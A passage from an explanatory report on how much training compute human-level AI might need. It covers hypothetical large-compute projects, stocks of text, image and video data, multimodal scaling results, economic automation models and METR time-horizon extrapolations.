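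Kokotajlo thinks that starting with advanced animals might save one or two orders of magnitude. He gives no figures for the other shortcuts, but points out that people bred dogs much faster than wolves evolved in the wild. He later suggested asking how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce a species as intelligent as humans. If the number were under a trillion, he thought the project would work. A trillion chimpanzees would fit the budget if raising each one takes about $10^{23}$ FLOP, a tenth of the compute for a human lifetime. A breeding programme is easier to picture than a rerun of all evolution, but nobody knows how much compute either would need.

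Skunkworks uses the compute for engineering. In one example, a NASA program designed antennas by varying them, simulating the results and keeping the best. A pair of them reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a contractor's conventionally designed pair. Kokotajlo imagines simulations that use a million times more compute, with 1,000 variations of every design over 1,000 generations. He isn't sure this would transform anything. A reader who worked in aerospace added that engineers often lack good measurements, such as how fuel moves in weightlessness, and that a faster computer can't supply them.

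In Neuromorph, researchers scan a brain and simulate its neurons in detail, at about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. They fill gaps in the scan with plausible guesses, run the simulated brain for a year, then try again with different guesses. At $10^{25}$ FLOP per brain, the compute budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the same search for the worm *C. elegans* would cost about 3 dollars, yet he knew of no convincing simulation of it. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify every neuron individually. Shah replied that even if it were a hundred times harder, it would cost only 300 dollars. He expected researchers to use up the budget searching through far too many unknown details, such as how to connect the neurons to each other and to the senses. Kokotajlo thought this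 project the least likely of the five to succeed, but still gave it more than a 50 percent chance.

Kokotajlo's 90 percent depends a good deal on having several projects, since only one has to work. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 97 percent. But they are not independent, because they share assumptions. After talking to people who disagreed with him, Kokotajlo put a 20 percent chance on the scaling trends levelling off within another six orders of magnitude, and thought this would probably stop both OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7). Carlsmith, who considered the same argument, gave a 65 percent chance that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough and a 25 percent chance that six would.

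One reviewer liked that the question exposes a hidden assumption. Estimates of how much compute an imagined system needs assume that the system is a sensible use of that compute, but there may be an easier way to get the same result. However, the reviewer found the five projects unconvincing because their descriptions give the amount of compute used and leave readers to imagine the results.

The same reviewer pointed out that researchers could try a small version of the Amp search with GPT-3. With about as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, they could evolve 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations, each running for one subjective day. Repeating the search with larger budgets would show whether extra generations keep producing better agents.

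## Learning jointly from text, images and video

An agent in a simulated world has to discover for itself much of what people have already written down, drawn or filmed. Developers can instead train one model on those records, combining text, images and video. In 2022, Boaz suggested using video, images and generated simulations to keep training larger models once text runs out. Unlike a simulation, recorded data is limited, which also limits how much compute a training run can use productively.

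### Turning images and video into tokens

An image has to become a sequence of tokens before a language model can use it. One method cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the network handles like a word. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allows up to 1,536 per image. Another method compresses the image into a short sequence of codes from a fixed dictionary. The network can then predict the next code just as it predicts the next word.

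Video takes many tokens because every frame is an image. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) take one frame a second and shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels. When they feed the pixels to the network directly, they split each frame into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives $16 \times 16 = 256$ tokens. An hour of video is then about 920,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for the words spoken in an hour.

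Other systems use very different numbers. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* reports that Chameleon-34B, a model for text and images, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens. OpenAI charged for 255 tokens for a picture of that size in June 2024, and one compact code needs only 32 tokens for a smaller picture. By the $6ND$ rule, a model with a trillion parameters uses $6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per training token, so an hour of video costs:

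| How the hour becomes tokens | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of continuous speech | 12,000 | $7 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 32 tokens per frame, 1 frame a second | 115,000 | $7 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 256 tokens per frame, 1 frame a second | 920,000 | $6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 1,024 tokens per frame, 1 frame a second | 3.7 million | $2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 256 tokens per frame, 20 frames a second, as in Dreamer 4 | 18 million | $10^{20}$ |

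By the $6ND$ rule, the bottom row takes about 1,500 times as much compute as the transcript. The true figure is higher if the model takes in the whole hour at once, because the rule leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another. In a network 8,192 numbers wide, comparing 920,000 tokens takes about nine times as much compute as the rule counts.

The number of tokens in an image determines how much compute it takes to process, but not how much the model can learn from it. In the 32-token code, each token is one of $2^{11}$ dictionary entries and so holds at most 11 bits, which gives at most 352 bits for the whole picture. A typical text dictionary has $2^{16}$ entries, or at most 16 bits per token, so Epoch AI counts the picture as $352/16 = 22$ text tokens. It uses 22 as its central guess for both an image and a second of video, within a range of 2 to 290. The low end comes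 partly from a 2020 estimate by Henighan and colleagues that a 32-by-32-pixel image adds about as much information as two or three words.

This conversion compares storage space, but English is so predictable that most of a text token's storage is redundant. A token carries only about 2.6 bits of information on average, if the 2024 refit of the scaling law estimates the entropy of text correctly. A picture whose 352 bits were all unpredictable would then contain as much information as about 130 text tokens. But most of that information might be detail such as the exact texture of a carpet, which would teach the model very little.

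### How much compute a stock of data can absorb

With 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of $D$ tokens calls for a model with $N = D/20$ parameters. The training compute is then

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2.$$

Doubling the data therefore quadruples the compute that a training run can use efficiently. The formula gives the size of the largest such run. It can be used to estimate the compute that human-level AI needs only if we assume that human-level AI takes about as much data as the world has recorded.

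*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of text from the number of pages in Google's index and the average amount of text on a page. Their updated figure is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They think that only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough for training, but that training on it several times can make it count for up to five times as much. These adjustments roughly cancel, and Epoch AI's summary of the update, of the same title, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Training on that much text could use $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, about 50 times the training compute of Grok 4.

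The estimates based on prediction error assumed there would always be enough text. With the refitted constants, training a model to write a scientific paper that passes a human judge would take an estimated $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. By the same formula, that run would need about 340 trillion tokens, which is close to the whole effective stock of text. Passing an ideal judge would need $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ tokens, or 30,000 times the text on the indexed web. More hardware would not make that run possible with existing text and 2022 methods.

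When data runs out, developers can still make some progress by training larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring as much improvement as two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute. After that, the loss hardly falls, because larger models can't reduce the part caused by limited data. Developers who prefer small models, which take less compute to run, reach the limit sooner. At 100 tokens per parameter, training on $D$ tokens uses only $0.06D^2$ FLOP of compute.

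Images and video raise the ceiling by an amount that depends mostly on how many tokens they count for:

| Stock | Tokens (trillions) | Compute it can absorb (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective stock of text | 300 | $3 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Text on the indexed web | 510 | $8 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Text, images and video, low end of Epoch AI's range | 450 | $6 \times 10^{28}$ |
| The same, with 22 tokens per image or second | 940 | $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
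| The same, by Villalobos and colleagues' figures | 2,160 | $1.4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| The same, high end of Epoch AI's range | 23,000 | $2 \times 10^{32}$ |

Epoch AI starts from about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that comes to 440 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the 500 trillion it counts for text. Epoch AI says adding images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would, but its central estimates give a factor of only 3.5. The tenfold figure would follow if images and video each supplied as many tokens as text.

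Raising the number of tokens per image from 2 to 290, with everything else fixed, raises the total from $9 \times 10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. The top of the range also depends on favourable assumptions about the other inputs. In Epoch AI's illustration, two quadrillion tokens of text and four quadrillion of images and video double by 2030, filters remove 80 percent, and the model trains on the remainder ten times. This counts repeated data as fully as new data, whereas Villalobos and colleagues let repetition multiply a dataset's effective size by at most five.

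The amount of video in the world is uncertain. Both analyses use a figure of about 10 trillion seconds for YouTube, which accounts for 7 percent of internet traffic. Epoch AI assumes there isn't much more video elsewhere, while Villalobos and colleagues divide YouTube's total by its share of traffic and get 14 times as much. They say they count a second of video as 30 tokens, but their total of 1,350 trillion tokens fits 10 tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second, the video alone would come to about 4,000 trillion tokens, and training on all the data together could use $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

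A raw token count can greatly overstate how much useful data there is. Astronomy and genomics data together come to about $10^{18}$ raw tokens, enough for a training run of $3 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP, but this data is extremely repetitive. At most 0.4 percent of the human genome differs between people, and Epoch AI thinks that removing duplicates would shrink the stock of biological sequences to tens of trillions of tokens.

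Video is easier to produce in bulk than text. If all seven billion camera sensors produced in 2020 recorded for a year, they would capture $2 \times 10^{17}$ seconds of video, more than a thousand times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the existing stock. Ten million people typing eight hours a day for a year would add only about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. But much of the new video would be of little use for training, since most of the cameras would be in people's pockets.

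Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that training data can keep growing until 2030. The research listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* between April and November 2026 includes no new estimate of the stocks of data.

### Whether images and video help with text

The formula treats a visual token as worth as much as a text token, but its actual worth depends on how the two kinds of data interact inside one network. They can compete, because the same parameters have to store what the model learns from both, or help each other, if something learned from pictures makes text easier to predict. Villalobos and colleagues report that Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2023 some synergy between text and several other kinds of data when they trained models on an even mix.

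Many systems train a language model and an image encoder separately and join them later, which is called late fusion. Early fusion instead trains one network on everything from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Early fusion did better at small sizes and was more efficient to train. Giving the network some weights specific to each kind of data improved it significantly, which suggests that the different kinds of data compete for capacity but that this competition is partly avoidable.

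Tong and colleagues found the same in a more direct comparison. Replacing part of each layer with separate weights for text and images lowered perplexity on text (the exponential of the loss) from 15.93 to 15.13, without increasing the computation per token.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion active parameters on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with 520 billion tokens of other data. The model trained with unlabelled video predicted ordinary web text at least as well as the text-only model did, but the one trained with captioned images did worse. They suspect this is because the captions read quite differently from normal prose. Every mixture did slightly worse than text alone on a second collection of text that was less like the training data.

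Video had almost no effect on text perplexity, good or bad, even though it doubled the training data. The lack of harm may also depend on the design, since these models already had separate weights for text and images. Perplexity measures prediction, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning.

Transfer from text to vision is much clearer than the reverse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data, with between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text added. Each increase in the share of text improved both the models' understanding of images and the images they generated. Their visual loss also fell, even when they had no text prompt to follow.

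Varied data can replace specialized data too. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text. The models trained on mixtures all did better. In another test, models had to predict what a robot would see after a given movement. Replacing half of the robot data with ordinary video improved their predictions, and in a run of 200 billion tokens, robot data had to make up only about 1 percent of the total. Training a model to act in the world may therefore require far less recorded action than video, as Dreamer 4's results also suggest.

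### An exchange rate between images and text

The most useful numbers on how training with images affects a model's learning of text come from Wu and colleagues. They trained models with between 71 million and 3 billion active parameters on up to 250 billion tokens of text, adding 0, 10, 20 or 30 image tokens for every 100 text tokens. They fitted curves to the text loss and used them to estimate how much compute each mixture needs to match a model trained only on text. The table divides this compute into the amounts used for text and for images, with the text-only model's compute set to 1.

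| Image tokens per 100 text tokens | Compute on text | Compute on images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.095 | 1.047 |
| 20 | 0.915 | 0.183 | 1.098 |
| 30 | 0.899 | 0.270 | 1.169 |

These models learn something about text from images, since they need less text to reach the same loss, but the images take more compute than the text they replace. For the first 10 image tokens, each FLOP used on images replaces about half a FLOP used on text. Between 20 and 30 image tokens, it replaces less than a fifth. These differences are small and depend on the assumption that all the curves have the same shape, so the exact rates are uncertain.

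If the pattern holds at larger scales, images will do little to relieve a shortage of text for a developer who cares only about performance on text. Under the formula $0.3D^2$, a 30 percent increase in tokens corresponds to 69 percent more compute. But in these measurements, adding 30 image tokens per 100 text tokens lowers the text loss only as much as 11 percent more compute would in a text-only run.

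However, a large gain in one skill may not show up in average loss. Wu and colleagues also gave their models written questions about mazes and maps, with no pictures. The models trained on images did better, by almost nothing at 71 million parameters but substantially at 3 billion. Their average score on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed. This is good evidence that spatial knowledge carries over from pictures to text. It doesn't show that training on pictures takes the least compute, because these models saw the images on top of the same amount of text as the others, which took up to 30 percent more compute, and extra text about mazes might have helped as much.

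The experiments also raise doubts about the formula's 20 tokens per parameter. In the models of Wu and colleagues, the best amount of text grew only as compute to the power of 0.35, compared with about 0.5 for Hoffmann and colleagues. At that rate, twice as much data would be enough for about seven times the compute, instead of four. But Wu and colleagues took the losses for short training runs from partway through longer ones, and a similar shortcut had misled Kaplan and colleagues. Tong and colleagues found that vision needs much more data relative to model size than language does, which would lower the amount of compute that can usefully be applied to a given stock of video. So the formula could be wrong in either direction for mixed data, and experiments on small models can't show by how much.

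### Is video needed at all?

Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality". They argue that a language model learns people's descriptions of objects without seeing the objects, and misses much of their geometry, physics and cause and effect. They also argue that good text is running out, while the supply of visual data is endless.

The success of language models counts against the stronger version of this view. Even Wu and colleagues, who argue for training on images, call the reasoning of existing language models remarkable. Developers have also put most of their compute into text. Epoch AI found that images made up between 10 and 40 percent of the training data of models that handle both text and images. The largest image-only model in its database used $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. People blind from birth become lawyers and mathematicians,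 so general intelligence doesn't require sight. But they have touch and movement, which a text model lacks.

None of this evidence is a clean test, because the leading models also train on some images and nobody has trained a text-only model of the same size for comparison. Whether a system needs images or video also depends on what it is for. Much remote work involves reading charts and clicking on things on a screen, which requires images but rarely video. Manual work requires vision as well as instructions, since a robot that has been told how to fold a shirt still has to see where the sleeve is.

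An hour of high-definition video takes up about a gigabyte, so one second of it is only about a seventh as large as a typical high-resolution photo, because most of each frame repeats the one before. Villalobos and colleagues note that the useful information in video may lie overwhelmingly in the spoken words. Ten trillion seconds of continuous speech would be about 33 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text on the indexed web. Developers could transcribe the speech with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train on the frames.

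Most of what the words leave out is motion, and common video frame rates discard much of it. A cup falls from a table in less than half a second, so a model given one frame a second often gets only the cup on the table and then the pieces on the floor. Twenty frames a second would show the fall but take 20 times the compute, and nearly all the extra tokens would show parts of the scene that hadn't changed. Better compression could reduce that compute a good deal by letting the network process only what moved.

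The evidence so far favours text for learning to reason about things people write about, and images for learning spatial skills and anything on a screen. The case for video is strongest for physical work. If human-level AI only has to do remote work, there is little reason to think a developer must first train it on all the world's video.

### Recorded data compared with simulated worlds

| | Text, images and video | Agents in simulated worlds |
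|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$, if the system needs all the data | $10^{28}$ to $10^{35}$, depending on the number of lifetimes |
| Source of data | what people have recorded | whatever the world generates, without limit |
| Training signal | an error on every token | rewards that may be minutes or years apart, unless the agent also learns to predict |
| What failure would look like | a model that predicts and describes well but can't carry out long tasks | agents that master their world and are helpless outside it |
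| Largest unknown | useful information per visual token | number of lifetimes |

The two ranges overlap, but the first is the most compute that can be used efficiently to train on the data, while the second is the compute that a hypothetical training programme would need.

Human learning suggests that the quantity of video isn't the real limit. Ten trillion seconds of video is about 10,000 lifetimes of 32 years. At 1,024 tokens a second, one lifetime of sight comes to $10^{12}$ tokens, which by the formula supports only $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training, as much as GPT-3 used. A person becomes generally intelligent on this amount, with help from evolution and other people. If a model needs thousands of times more, it is limited by how it learns, or by being unable to act and observe the results, as much as by the supply of video.

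Simulated worlds provide that chance, but generating the experience can take more compute than learning from it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games for AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught Go program, as on training the network. Generating text might take less. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters generates training data for one with ten times its training compute, and so $\sqrt{10}$ times its parameters. If the smaller model uses ten times the usual compute on each token to raise the quality, that takes $10 \times 2N = 20N$ FLOP per token. Training the larger model takes $6 \times \sqrt{10}N \approx 19N$ FLOP per token, so generating the data would roughly double the total compute. Epoch AI calls this very speculative, since the extra compute may not improve the text enough, and models that train on too much of their own output can get worse.

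Developers can combine the routes by training a model on recorded data first and then letting it practise in simulation. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, the first stage would use up to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. If simulating the world takes little compute, a thousand lifetimes of practice for a brain-sized agent would add $10^{27}$ FLOP, less than 1 percent of that upper figure. A million lifetimes would add $10^{30}$ FLOP, more than three times the upper figure.

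## Working back from the tasks AI systems already do

AI systems already do some of the work that people do for a living, and researchers know roughly how much compute it took to train several of them. If ability grows with compute in a regular way, researchers can extrapolate from those systems to estimate how much compute the rest of the work would take. To do so, they need a measure of ability that rises with compute and a point on it that counts as human-level.

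### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* for Open Philanthropy measures AI's ability by the share of cognitive tasks it can do, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so deciding how to fix a leak is part of a plumber's cognitive work, but turning the wrench isn't. AI must be able to do a task "readily", meaning that organizations could profitably rearrange their work within a year to have AI do it.

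Davidson's best guess is that AI could perform all these tasks after training with $10^{36}$ FLOP and the algorithms of 2020. This is effective compute, so if algorithms became ten times as efficient, $10^{35}$ physical FLOP would be enough. He says he used Cotra's distribution of training requirements, although his median is 10 to 100 times the centre of her weighted estimates. The figure therefore depends on her assumptions about the brain and training horizons, not on anything AI systems already do.

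His own contribution is the gap between the effective compute at which AI can perform 20 percent of tasks and the amount at which it can perform all of them. He chose 20 percent because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 percent, while at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20 percent point at $10^{32}$ FLOP. He considers anything from one to eight plausible, after weighing this evidence:

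| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing systems | $10^{27}$ effective FLOP probably wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks | under 9 |
| Progress of language models | GPT-3 took 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and two more steps of that size might cross the gap | about 5 |
| Brain size | a brain ten times as large might add 120 IQ points | about 2 |
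| Trouble automating parts of jobs | AI that can usefully take over part of a job may be close to doing all of it | smaller |
| Training horizon | the easy tasks might need 10-second data points and the rest month-long ones | more than 5 |

The brain-size estimate is the least reliable. Davidson starts from data suggesting that a brain 10 percent larger adds about 5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or 120 points, but that extrapolates far beyond the range of human brain sizes. The estimate also ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. A system that translates very well and does little else can take over some paid work long before it resembles a person of any IQ, which would widen the gap. Davidson's figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between arguments for about two and arguments for five or more.

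If someone could observe how much compute AI needs to readily perform 20 percent of cognitive work, Davidson's range for the gap between that point and the full requirement would give an estimate of the full requirement without any estimate of the brain. For example, if 20 percent took $10^{29}$ effective FLOP, the full requirement would be between $10^{30}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP. Grok 4 is near $10^{29}$ on his scale if training has become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI. Davidson's best guess is that 20 percent of tasks would take a thousand times as much. But nobody has measured the share of tasks that existing systems can do, and Davidson concedes that such percentages are mostly not straightforward to measure.

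### What each task costs to run

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, turns the gap into a formula. It orders tasks from easiest to hardest and assumes that each tenfold increase in effective training compute automates an equal share of them. If almost nothing is automated at the start, the share is

$$f = 1 - \frac{\log_{10}(T/C)}{G},$$

where $C$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, $T$ is the amount needed for full automation, and $G$ is the gap in orders of magnitude. The formula applies when $C$ is between $T/10^{G}$ and $T$.

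Take a gap of eight and a training run of $10^{30}$ FLOP. If full automation needs $10^{34}$ FLOP, AI can do half of all tasks. If it needs $10^{36}$, AI can do a quarter, and if it needs $10^{32}$, three quarters. The gap matters just as much: with a gap of four and a requirement of $10^{34}$, the same run would automate nothing new. (GATE counts effective compute from 2025 and Davidson from 2020, so at threefold progress a year his $10^{36}$ is about $4 \times 10^{33}$ in GATE's units.)

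Davidson found that run-time compute rarely limited automation in his model. GATE models it in more detail, specifying how many effective FLOP each task requires per year of work. This requirement rises exponentially from the easiest task to the hardest, so if the easiest took $10^{20}$ FLOP a year and the hardest $10^{24}$, a task halfway between them would take $10^{22}$. Dividing the compute available for a task by its requirement gives the number of "digital workers" doing it.

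The brain gives one way to set the cost of the hardest task. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain performs about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a year. Allowing one to two orders of magnitude for less efficient software gives roughly $10^{24}$, and two orders of uncertainty in each direction make the range $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$. GATE assumes that a dollar of hardware performs $10^{18}$ FLOP a year, a figure based on Nvidia's H100 chip, and that the world initially spends about 200 billion dollars a year on AI compute. With those figures, the choice of run-time cost has these effects:

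| Cost of the hardest task (FLOP a year) | Hardware for one digital worker | Workers that $200 billion of hardware could run |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | $10,000 | 20 million |
| $10^{24}$ | $1 million | 200,000 |
| $10^{26}$ | $100 million | 2,000 |

The world's labour force is about 3.6 billion people. Even in the top row, AI would replace few of these workers at first, but at a price many employers would pay. In the bottom row, the technology would exist but hardly anyone could afford it. These figures leave out electricity and assume that chips run at peak speed, but better algorithms would lower the costs.

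A developer can also make up for too little training by using more compute at run time. In GATE, if a task calls for ten times the compute of the largest training run, the compute needed to run it rises by a factor of $10^{m}$, and this substitution works only up to a limit. With $m = 1$, the hardest task in the middle row would then take $10^{25}$ FLOP a year.

For simplicity, Epoch AI assumed a straight line from compute to automation, but GATE would work with any other curve. GATE also leaves out data shortages and the new kinds of work that may appear as AI takes over old ones. The model is useful for seeing how much each input matters, but it can't show whether full automation takes $10^{32}$ or $10^{36}$ FLOP. To find that out, researchers need to measure how ability grows with compute.

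### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives AI systems software tasks and compares the results with how long the same tasks take professional engineers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method and reanalyse METR's data on 228 tasks. For each AI system, METR fits the curve

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t,$$

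where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ is one half. For GPT-4, it is about 4 minutes.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) takes from earlier theoretical work a simple reason to expect the time horizon to grow as a power of training compute. Suppose a task has $n$ independent steps and the system fails each with probability $\varepsilon$. It completes the task with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so it succeeds half the time when $n \approx 0.69/\varepsilon$. An error rate of 1 percent allows about 69 steps, and 0.1 percent allows about 690. So if the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or make an early choice that ruins the later steps.

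Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the power from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them comes close to holding algorithms fixed. The researchers measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

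Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same data, leaving the larger ones with too little. After a correction for this, based on Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the fit improved to 95 percent. The slope was about 0.454:

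$$\text{time horizon} \propto C^{0.454}.$$

With algorithms held fixed, doubling the horizon therefore takes 4.6 times the compute, and a tenfold increase takes 160 times.

Whitfill and colleagues also cite history as evidence for a power law, since compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. This evidence is weaker, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years fit a power law, whether or not one causes the other. Astral Codex Ten points to another problem, a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began to use much more compute at run time. The comparison within model families avoids these problems, but it covers only two families.

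### Extending the line to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2,500 times GPT-4's horizon. With a slope of 0.454, reaching a one-month horizon takes 30 million times GPT-4's training compute, or $6 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP with GPT-4's algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues used the slope and the growth of horizons to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a wide 95 percent interval of about 1.9 to 37. If all of this uncertainty came from the slope, and horizons doubled every seven months, the slope would lie between about 0.24 and 0.59.

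| Slope | Compute needed to double the horizon | Training compute for a one-month horizon (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 3.2 times | $10^{31}$ |
| 0.454 | 4.6 times | $6 \times 10^{32}$ |
| 0.24 | 18 times | $3 \times 10^{39}$ |

This somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty in the slope, because the published interval also reflects uncertainty about how fast horizons grew. But it assumes the line stays straight. A curve that flattens at higher compute fits the two families slightly better and would raise all three results.

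The estimate is much lower if algorithms keep improving. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's total research compute, which includes experiments as well as training, grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of its systems. If that continues and training's share of the total stays the same, a horizon 2,500 times GPT-4's would come with a training run of about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Better algorithms would have to make up the remaining factor of about 12,000.

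Starting from a newer system would make the extrapolation shorter. A month is only about ten times as long as a 16-hour horizon, and reaching it would take about 170 times the compute at the central slope. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newest models' training compute is also unknown.

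Equal steps in the logarithm of human time may not be equally hard for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon falls within that range, so it is an uncertain starting point. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and difficulty could level off or rise steeply beyond that.

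Even a reliable figure for month-long tasks would not be an estimate of the compute human-level AI needs, because it would apply only to software tasks that a program can score, and to success only half the time. If failures are independent at each step, a system's 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, so succeeding on month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would take another twelvefold increase in compute. In other fields, the time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. As Nguyen and Fithian report, METR found that human time hardly predicted AI's success at understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that it was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

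### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index rates AI models by their benchmark results, not by how long tasks take people. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI uses item-response theory, a method from standardized testing, to jointly estimate the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150.

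*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out such a framework, describes earlier evidence on how benchmark scores relate to compute. One line of work found that a few underlying factors explained much of the variation in benchmark results and, within some model families, rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. A 2024 analysis by Owen found that compute predicted benchmark performance moderately well.

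These relationships don't give a compute requirement, because no score on the index represents human-level ability. Comparisons between model families also mix the effects of compute and algorithms. The index takes a model's best result on each benchmark regardless of how much run-time compute it used, so two models with the same training compute can get different scores because one spends longer on each question.

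Nguyen and Fithian calculated a similar ability score from METR's data, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the score matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). The time horizon therefore behaves much like a capability index expressed in human time. Using human time lets researchers name a target such as a month, but it also requires the doubtful assumption that difficulty keeps rising steadily with the time tasks take people.

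### Two kinds of horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a finished system can do. It is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length, which is also a length of time but measures how much experience a system needs to get one useful training signal.

The time between a system's training signals can be shorter or longer than the tasks it later performs. A language model gets a signal on every token it predicts, but it may later write a program that would take a person an hour. A chess program that learns only from final results gets one signal per game, even though its only job after training may be to choose single moves.

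In a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses METR's results to test her anchors. He notes that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are progressing through tasks that take hours. He concludes that "the 'seconds' anchor is ruled out". His conclusion would follow if the anchor claimed that human-level AI only has to plan a few seconds ahead.

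Cotra's short-horizon anchor is instead the claim that training on data points of 17 minutes or less could make a model transformative. Its median requirement is $10^{31}$ FLOP, about a hundred times Grok 4's effective compute, so the shortcomings of systems trained with that much less compute can't rule the anchor out.

If anything, METR's results make short training horizons more plausible, since systems built on next-token prediction now complete tasks that take people hours. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which may reward a model only at the end of a long task, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that. A better test would compare models trained with equal compute on different mixtures of short and long data points. It would support Cotra's longer-horizon anchors if time horizons stopped growing with more short data points and grew again once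 developers added long ones.

Alexander also doubts that human-level AI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks and hand them over when they change jobs. This is a good reason to think that a system needn't complete year-long tasks by itself, but it doesn't show how much experience the system needs to learn the shorter ones. The choice between short and long horizons moves Cotra's median by seven orders of magnitude, though Alexander argues that it matters little compared with the twelve orders of magnitude of compute that AI has to cross.

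## Why the requirement moves: better algorithms and more thinking at run time

The training compute needed for human-level AI depends on the algorithms available and on how the model is used. Cotra's median of about $10^{34}$ FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2020. Training an equally capable system in 2026 would take less, because researchers have since found better network designs, training methods and data. Letting the finished system think for longer about each task could reduce the training compute further.

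### Effective compute

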